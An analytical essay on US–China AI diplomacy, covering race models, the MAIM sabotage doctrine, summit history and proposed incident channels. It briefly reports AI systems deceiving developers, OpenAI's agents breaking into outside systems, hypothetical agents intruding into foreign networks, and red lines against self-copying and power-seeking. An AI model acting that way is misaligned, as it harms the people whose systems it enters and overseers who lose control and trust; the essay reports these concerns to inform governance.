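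Based on the table, restraint is the better choice for a country when *p*, its confidence that its rival will show restraint, is greater than 10 ÷ (100*q* + 3), where *q* is the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 10%, the country must be at least 77% confident in its rival, and if it is 20%, about 43%. A government that believes the danger is high can therefore accept an agreement with weaker proof of compliance, but it still needs some.

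Once the rival is racing, however, the size of the danger makes no difference in this table. Joining the race is better by exactly 10 whether *q* is 1% or 50%. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same thing in a more elaborate model in which two players choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Both players suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to wait. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan argues that a smaller disaster would not stop the race either, because there would still be a reward for coming first. This weakens the hope that an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis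 would lead the two governments to negotiate.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025. As Tan summarises their work, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. Their finding is compatible with Tan's because they study countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan studies countries already in one.

Tan's result also depends on the follower facing the same chance of catastrophe whether or not it races, which may well be false. Suppose each racing country has an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the total risk rises from 15% with one racer to about 28% with two. Using the table's values, a country would lose 25 by staying out and about 28 by joining, so it should stay out even while its rival races. At 5% per country, it should still join. The choice therefore depends largely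 on how much danger a second project adds. It adds a lot if accidents come from haste, since each competitor makes the other hurry, but little if both projects would fail for the same technical reason.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country starts ahead and each racer carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is bad enough relative to the prize for winning, both countries pause whatever the other does. If it is too mild relative to the prize, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these cases, the result can be the stag hunt, or it can be that the leader would rather pause but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain, as does doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed,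 and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The 15% figure comes from surveys in which researchers guessed the odds of very bad outcomes, so it is not much more reliable than the numbers in the table.

Governments will also disagree about the risk, *q*, and act on their own estimates. If Washington puts it at 3% and Beijing at 15%, Washington will race regardless, and Beijing, expecting this, will probably race too. Because the less worried government can lead both to race, they have a strong reason to compare their assessments of the danger, which was the first thing Kissinger and Allison wanted the presidents to discuss.

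The table leaves out the companies that make many of the decisions. It also allows no partial restraint and only one round, though governments can watch each other and adjust. The risk of war is missing too. A race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and that would make racing less attractive than the table suggests. The table also gives neither country the option of attacking the other's AI project.

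### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think this last option would shape the whole contest. They argue that a great power would sabotage any rival's project to build an AI that might dominate or destroy it. If every government knows this, they say, none will openly bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deliberate echo of MAD.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. A government would begin by spying on its rival's laboratories. It might then secretly interfere with a training run, so that the finished model performed poorly and the developers did not know why. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply. It could then physically attack the data centre and, at the extreme, threaten targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* includes the energy infrastructure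 needed for training among the possible targets of physical strikes.

Deterrence can work only if governments can detect a dangerous AI project and act against it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that they can. They say that training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. They add that most laboratories have very lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

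Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger for sabotage be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. A country that began one might leap far ahead or lose control, and they think either would justify sabotage. They want governments to discuss such red lines in advance, make their escalation steps clear, and allow some verification. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until governments could build something more stable, but do not claim it would last as long as nuclear deterrence has.

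Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already called in 2023 for an international ban on frontier AI development whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. The attacks he proposed would enforce an agreement, whereas under MAIM in its most basic form, each government would decide for itself when its rival had gone too far.

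### Whether the threat would work

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised what may be the hardest objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A country threatened with an attack on its AI programme loses the programme if it gives in, and also if it ignores the threat and the attack succeeds, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails or never comes. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because a country that refrains from a nuclear attack keeps what it already has.

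Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still steer a rival toward safer methods, and that even a determined rival would have to spend money and time protecting itself. This is a good answer if the demand is narrow, because a country that may keep an ordinary AI programme and gives up only fully automated research has something to lose by defying the threat. The answer is weak, however, if the rival government believes it will win through automated research.

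The threat of sabotage must also be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, in which case American nuclear weapons would deter the sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

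Critics also doubt that anyone could say when to attack. A nuclear launch is a single event, whereas AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would prompt China to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work even if the threshold is somewhat vague. They note that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks it would retaliate against, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. But the automation of research happens on a company's own servers, where it is harder for outsiders to detect than a blackout. An attacker with poor intelligence might start a war over a harmless project, or wait until a dangerous one was finished.

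Governments may also have little time to decide. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis of MIRI argued a recursion could finish in days or weeks, though they say most projections give it months to years. If Abecassis is right, a government would have to draw its red line much earlier, when the threat would be harder to justify.

Hendrycks and Khoja object that much of this criticism judges MAIM as if it relied on retaliation. MAIM works by preemption, they say, so it needs neither a surviving second strike nor a known attacker. They are right that a ruined training run delays a project no matter who ruined it. But they also want governments to signal growing alarm through mild sabotage before escalating, and that signal won't work as intended if the developer blames a software bug or the wrong country.

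MAIM's defenders also say that critics blame it for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. With or without a doctrine, governments will spy on each other's laboratories and fear what they find. But a declared policy of sabotage adds to the danger, because it commits leaders to act and gives their armed forces a reason to prepare. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

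### Exposed or protected data centres

The two camps give governments opposite advice about protecting their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening data centres in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A reply posted below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, evidently by a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, says that states should work to keep AI projects vulnerable as the technology changes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. It also predicts that deterrence will slow AI development for a while but not stop it permanently.

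Mazarr thinks MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence. He argues that the Cold War superpowers avoided direct war because neither could strike first without suffering retaliation, and that MAIM would make first strikes the normal way of keeping order. He would prefer that the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, stay close to the frontier, and exchange formal promises with China not to attack each other's projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War to propose a strategy of resilience. They do not intend it to win the race or to slow it.

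The Cold War rule was to protect missiles and leave cities exposed. Exposed cities served as hostages, which made both sides more careful, while exposed missiles invited an early attack and gave their owner a reason to use them quickly. Leaving a data centre exposed could have either effect, but a project on the verge of superintelligence seems much more like a missile, so Mazarr has the better reading of nuclear history on this point. A rival would want to destroy the project before it was finished, and its owner, knowing this, would hurry to finish it.

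His alternative assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country gets a sudden, overwhelming lead. If he is wrong, a well-defended American data centre won't reassure Beijing, and a promise not to attack it may not last. Protecting data centres also doesn't reduce the danger of developers losing control of an AI system, which can happen in a fortified data centre as well as in an exposed one. Hiding and dispersing the hardware would make it harder for either government to check that the other was keeping to any limit they later agreed.

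## Talks between presidents and governments

Kissinger and Allison wanted the two presidents to talk first. A president can overrule departments that disagree, as American ones do about China. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has been more hawkish.

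At a summit, leaders normally agree on a general aim, which gives their officials a mandate to negotiate. The officials work out the details and take whatever they cannot settle to the next summit, whose date serves as their deadline. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which at most 1,320 could be missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Their officials took until June 1979 to turn those two numbers into the second SALT treaty, partly because they disagreed over whether American cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber counted toward the limits. The mandates on AI have contained no numbers and very little else for officials to work from.

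### From San Francisco to Geneva

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, a month after *Foreign Affairs* published the article. Each government then issued its own summary of the meeting. The White House wrote that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. Beijing listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the summit's results, along with cooperation against drugs and renewed military contact. Neither summary specified a question for officials to resolve or a deadline.

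The officials first met six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Chhabra and Center worked on technology, whereas Yang managed relations with the United States. The two sides issued no joint statement, and their separate accounts of the meeting reflected this difference in roles. The United States described an exchange about safety and risk, and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China said it had objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

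No second round followed under Biden, probably because the two governments wanted different talks. The Americans had come to discuss the dangers of AI, while the Chinese wanted relief from chip controls, which Washington tightened again that December. Biden also withdrew from the presidential race ten weeks after Geneva, and Beijing had little reason to offer anything to officials who would soon leave office. He and Xi did agree on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024, but the AI dialogue had lapsed.

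### The gap, and a second start

The Trump administration held no official AI dialogue with China in 2025. The two governments spent much of that year fighting over tariffs. In July the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", and three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a trade truce.

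Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) described the reopening of talks as a "procedural breakthrough", but saw a harder test in whether the two sides could move on to practical cooperation and whether later presidential meetings would confirm and extend the results. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Biden and Xi had also agreed to such a dialogue two and a half years earlier.

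The two governments took four months to work out the details of this mandate. In July, Reuters cited five unnamed sources as saying that Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September, but the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided, according to Quartz (2026). Bessent's counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice-premier who runs China's economic negotiations with Washington. The two men already met regularly about tariffs, and they discussed AI at their eighth round of trade consultations, in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit.

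China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The wording is accurate but leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, adds that the two teams discussed the technology's risks and public benefits, agreed to create a channel for serious incidents, and planned to meet again before the end of the year.

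### The Washington summit and the name of the technology

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two presidents approved what Bessent and He had prepared. Their governments published accounts that match closely but use different terms for the technology.

| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice of term |
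| **Dialogue** | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on AI |
| **Next meeting** | By November 2026 | In November |
| **Incidents** | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |

The American column follows the White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The Chinese column comes from two Xinhua articles of 26 September, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

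Trump had announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. He thought the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. After the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. But the fact sheet stated that the two leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed. It said the technology was still developing and the parties could seek consensus as it did.

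For now the disagreement does little harm, since both governments are clearly describing the same dialogue and the same channel. It would matter more in a written rule, because a rule about "SI" could apply to almost every AI model or to none that exists. AI researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and many doubt that anyone has built one. The White House's usage covers chatbots as well. The fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), does not settle the question, because it applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them.

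Undefined terms have caused disputes in arms control before. The 1972 agreement on missile launchers barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States published its own definition, and the Soviet Union soon deployed a missile much larger than the one it replaced. Many Americans regarded this as cheating, although the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition.

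Trump and Xi promised to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear diplomacy, strategic stability usually means that neither side could gain by striking first. But in the fact sheet, which also covers coal exports and children's car seats, the term describes the relationship as a whole.

The Washington summit settled almost nothing about how the dialogue would work. The two governments named no permanent members and set no agenda beyond "risks and benefits". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the new channel.

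### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This gave the officials their first concrete agenda. He did not commit to slowing AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes, and he warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

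China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), he called on both countries to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences, and named trade, science and technology, and contacts between the two peoples as areas to expand. Xie talked about the relationship as a whole, while Bessent had talked about testing and alerts. The delegations in Geneva had differed in much the same way.

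Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese readout also announced an action plan for the wider relationship. The White House had not published a readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared later that week.

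The American account of the Shenzhen talks therefore comes mostly from what officials said afterwards. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks mentions this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Trump told reporters on 20 November that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be, when anyone would negotiate them or how they would apply to either country.

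This was still a change of position for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But a spoken promise gives officials little to work from. If American negotiators bring a draft on guardrails to the next round, their Chinese counterparts can reasonably ask what the two presidents agreed, and no public text from both governments records this.

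### The November round and the Miami summit

UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for their next official dialogue and were preparing for it within the trade mechanism. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the round as due that month. As of 4 December, neither government is known to have announced that the dialogue took place, and no result is public. The officials may have met without announcing it, or the meeting may have been postponed.

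Whether a delay would break a promise depends on which text is used. The Chinese statement called for a round in November, but according to UDN's account of the New York talks, it could take place at any time in the last quarter. The White House promised only an "exchange" by November, which The Korea Times took to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, Washington had kept its promise by 19 November, whatever happened on the 27th. It would have done so in little more than name, because the presidents were supposed to receive work from their officials, who had had only eight weeks since the last summit.

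Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 (G20) summit of large economies in Miami. Trump announced the meeting in September, and The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* still listed it in late November. No AI agenda for Miami is public. The obvious step would be to put the guardrails and the military understanding in writing, or at least to tell officials to do so. The presidents could also agree again that their governments should talk, as they did in Beijing and Washington.

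### The Treasury in charge

Gerard Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation to the first SALT negotiations, which included soldiers and weapons experts. Finance officials would not have led nuclear talks in the Cold War. Kissinger also negotiated separately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, without telling Smith. In May 1971 their private talks broke a deadlock over whether to negotiate about missile defences alone or together with offensive missiles. But they left unclear whether the limits would cover missiles on submarines, which the experts had to settle later.

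Bessent's position is closer to Kissinger's than to Smith's. He has the president's confidence and a working relationship with a senior Chinese official, both of which are hard to replace. Because his channel already handles trade, he can also discuss chip controls, which Beijing cares about, alongside safety. Kissinger would probably have approved of combining the two, since he tried to link arms talks to Soviet behaviour elsewhere.

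If China can trade cooperation on AI safety for tariff relief, it has a reason to withhold that cooperation until it gets the relief, even when the safety measure would benefit China anyway. The United States has the same incentive to hold back. Linking the two issues also makes the AI talks depend on the trade relationship. The tariff truce runs only to 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the two sides will lose the setting for their AI talks.

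Talks between the presidents have so far survived some strain. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. China's commerce ministry said this violated the presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump. On 24 November the ministry extended its pause on restrictions on exporting gallium and other minerals used in chips to the United States. The talks have held up better than the Geneva channel, which lapsed after one meeting even though no crisis had interrupted it.

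The lack of expertise is a more serious weakness. Neither Bessent nor He can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good, and a treasury has no particular reason to employ people who can. SALT worked fairly well because Smith's delegation could fill in the details Kissinger had left vague. The AI dialogue needs a similar group working under its leaders, with people who test models and, if the talks are to cover military uses, military officers. UDN reports that in November the two sides were still deciding who would take part.

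### Modest results and confidence

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, argues that the relationship can support only modest results. Bessent's remarks support this view. On the day he described the military understanding, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that sees its rival's models as the danger will not readily accept limits on its own. An ambitious agreement might also fail publicly and cause the smaller ones to fail too.

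Trump is also constrained at home. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that he now had less room to deliver what he had promised. The result could give him more room on AI, however. House Democrat Yassamin Ansari responded to a leading AI executive's warning by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She is only one member, but a Congress with more members who share her views would be easier to persuade of joint guardrails than of more chip sales.

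Those who expect more from the talks think dialogue builds confidence and makes larger agreements possible later. If they are right, each round should commit the two governments to a little more than the one before. The record is mixed. The presidents agreed to hold a dialogue in November 2023, but new talks in May 2026 had to begin with the same agreement, and in September the presidents established the dialogue again, this time with an incident channel. That is very little progress since 2023, although the pace since May 2026 has been quite fast. Within six months, the two sides had met, agreed on a channel, named testing as a subject and reached a spoken understanding about military decisions.

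The recent pace of talks may be due more to domestic politics than to mutual confidence. Xi wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027, and Trump wanted a success after losing the midterm elections. Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had never done for another leader, but Trump had done the same for him in September. Neither government can learn from these events what the other is building.

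In arms control, confidence has a narrower meaning. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and most European countries promised to give 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, so that an army on exercise was less likely to be mistaken for an invasion force. This did not require the countries to like or trust each other. An exchange of testing methods could work in a similar way if each side learned which dangers the other looks for and what it does when it finds them. The two sides learn much less from a general exchange about "risks and benefits".

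McGuire's view is therefore easier to reconcile with the hopes for confidence than it first appears. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a reason to talk even if Washington expects China to remain hostile. But Beijing can use the talks for the same purpose, and each delegation may say less because it knows the other is there to gather information.

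McGuire may be right about how much the two governments can agree on, but this is unproven, because neither has publicly proposed anything much larger and been refused. Washington could easily test the claim by asking for something specific, such as a joint written list of the capabilities both countries test for before releasing a model. It would learn more from a refusal than from another round of general discussion.

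### Diplomatic and technical speed

Kissinger and Allison warned that AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. The research organisation METR measures the pace of AI progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finding the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. That length is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model evaluated in March 2026.

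That is an increase of at least 270 times in three years, or about eight doublings, one every four and a half months or less. At that rate, the four months between the Beijing summit and the New York talks were nearly long enough for one doubling, and the 28 months between Geneva and New York, when no official AI dialogue took place, were long enough for six. The two governments are known to have held two official rounds of talks since San Francisco.

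METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because its tasks are too short for the newest models. The danger a model poses also does not rise in direct proportion to the length of the software tasks it can do. But the gap is so wide that a more cautious measure would not close it.

The talks have sped up. Officials took six months to meet after San Francisco and four after Beijing, and the plan after Washington was to meet again within about two. Diplomacy can still be useful without keeping pace with AI. A promise to warn each other of accidents makes as much sense for a model that can work for a week as for one that can work for a minute. AI's rapid progress is a much bigger problem for rules tied to a particular level of capability, which may be out of date before officials finish writing them.

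The first US–Soviet SALT talks opened in November 1969. In 1970, while the talks were still under way, the United States began to deploy missiles that each carried three separately aimed warheads. The agreement of May 1972 froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads, and both arsenals kept growing under the freeze. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what such missiles would mean.

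Abiri's article in Caixin proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system, a subject that would stay relevant longer. A duty to test would apply to every new model, however capable, although officials would have to keep revising the tests. Such a duty would also fit what Bessent said he expected to discuss, so the presidents could include it in the officials' mandate at Miami without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

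## Agreeing on the dangers and warning each other of incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other of incidents, but they haven't said publicly what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu suggests in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it could be a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash.

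The missing definition matters because each government will also draw conclusions from the other's silence. Suppose Beijing expects a call about any serious computer break-in that starts in America, but Washington plans to call only when people might get hurt. If an American AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) then breaks into a Chinese company's computers by accident and Washington doesn't call, Beijing may well conclude that the break-in was deliberate.

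### What the Cold War arrangements required

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The meetings became regular and are the best-known Track II dialogue in arms control. Governments only had to let their scientists attend. Because Soviet participants needed official approval, the Americans could never be sure they were hearing private opinions, but American arguments also had a fair chance of reaching Moscow. In 1964 Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann used a Pugwash meeting to argue that missile defences would fuel the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical, as Kosygin was at the Glassboro summit in 1967, but some of the scientists changed their minds before the two governments negotiated the ABM Treaty. It is hard to know how much this affected Soviet policy.

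The hotline required somewhat more. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. Each had to maintain the equipment on its own territory and get messages to its leader promptly, but neither had to send any. Although people call it the red telephone, it carried typed text, which gives leaders time to think and makes translation errors less likely. Lyndon Johnson used it well during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, he told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. The Soviet navy might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

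In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed on when they had to use the hotline. Each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to war. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless. Both governments had to report unidentified objects picked up by their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of war, and to give notice of test missiles that would fly beyond their own territory toward the other country. Either could ask the other for information about other puzzling nuclear incidents. In a very serious accident in 1966, an American bomber had broken up over Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. The 1971 terms would probably not have required a call to Moscow, because the duty to notify depended on the risk of war rather than the damage.

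The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to prevent dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations and signal their intentions, and it barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other navy's ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents. Neither navy had to give up a ship or stay out of any part of the ocean, which probably explains why both accepted the rules. Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't stop. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

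### Calls that Beijing did not take

The United States and China have had crisis lines since the 1990s, with poor results. Their leaders agreed on a direct line in 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had chosen the wrong building, partly because of outdated maps, but many people in China have never believed this. President Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for a week.

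In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, and American diplomats spent hours trying to get a Chinese official to answer the phone. The two defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, and Beijing refused.

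Faulty equipment was not to blame in any of these cases. Many Chinese officials believe crisis lines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, so they have a reason to withhold contact when they object to what those forces are doing. Chinese officers also can't say much until the party leadership has settled its position.

The two militaries are still working on a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which they agreed in September 2026 to conclude "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes.

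An AI channel might work better than the military hotlines because Beijing would have a strong practical reason to answer. An AI agent may still be inside a Chinese network when Washington calls, whereas after a collision at sea the damage has already happened and Beijing loses little by waiting a week.

### The scientists' red lines

The closest AI counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award, signed a statement with five red lines. They said that no AI system should:

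- "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance";
- act to "unduly increase its power and influence";
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm";
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

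This list would be poor guidance for a duty officer, though the agreement between scientists from rival countries is impressive. Much of it concerns what a system can do, and a dangerous ability can exist for months without producing anything to report. Words such as "unduly" and "serious" leave a lot to judgment. The item on cyberattacks depends on financial losses, which the victim may not know for weeks.

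Later statements proposed more of what a warning channel requires. In Venice in September 2024, the group called on each state to create authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and called on those authorities to prepare a global contingency plan together. In Shanghai in July 2025, it called for red lines that others could verify, partly because of growing evidence that AI systems deceive their developers. Yao had recently warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

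Other unofficial talks have included people closer to government or the AI companies. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and security in 2019, led by John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Its participants have worked on a glossary of AI terms so that experts in each country know what the other side means. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva.

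A glossary would be useful because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both AI "safety", which in English usually concerns accidents and loss of control, and "security", which usually concerns attackers, as the researcher Zhu Yan explains in CCTV News' *玉渊谭天丨摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实* (2026). An agreement to report "*anquan* incidents" could therefore cover an AI agent that escapes its developer, a hacker who steals the agent, or both. The two countries also classify risks differently. A Chinese standards committee divides them into dangers within the technology, dangers that arise in its use and dangers that follow from its use, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has seven categories, including discrimination, privacy and misuse.

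CCTV News adds that Americans worry about AI devastating humanity, while the Chinese worry about concrete harms from AI in use. This contrast is oversimplified, as Yao's warning shows, but if officials hold these views, they will disagree about which incidents warrant a call to the other side.

### Whether anyone in government listened

According to CCTV News, experts can agree on a point in Track II talks and pass it to policy circles, and national leaders can eventually confirm it. The broadcaster's main example is the incident channel. The two founders of AI Safety Connect, which works on AI governance with governments and the United Nations, told CCTV News that they had long promoted such a channel. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a central figure in the unofficial talks, said that the channel served China's interests.

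This is evidence that experts wanted the channel before the presidents agreed to it, but it doesn't show that the experts caused the agreement. CCTV is a state broadcaster, and its account fits Beijing's picture of cooperation at every level. Nobody has published an official draft that borrowed the experts' wording. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about at least some of the Geneva meetings in 2023, but that doesn't show that the meetings influenced them. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, which gave Washington and Beijing an obvious reason to want a channel regardless of the experts' advice.

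Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, according to Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS). The experts had called for much the same thing in their Venice statement two years earlier. It's plausible that they influenced him, since several of the Chinese experts advise their government, but early warning is also a standard part of Chinese policy on disasters and public health.

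The unofficial meetings also carried on after the official dialogue lapsed, so the governments had people to consult when they started again.

### Risk levels instead of red lines

Liu Chong thinks fixed red lines are the wrong place to start. He directs research on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which is linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He set out his proposal days after the Washington summit. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks, and Choi summarises them in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*.

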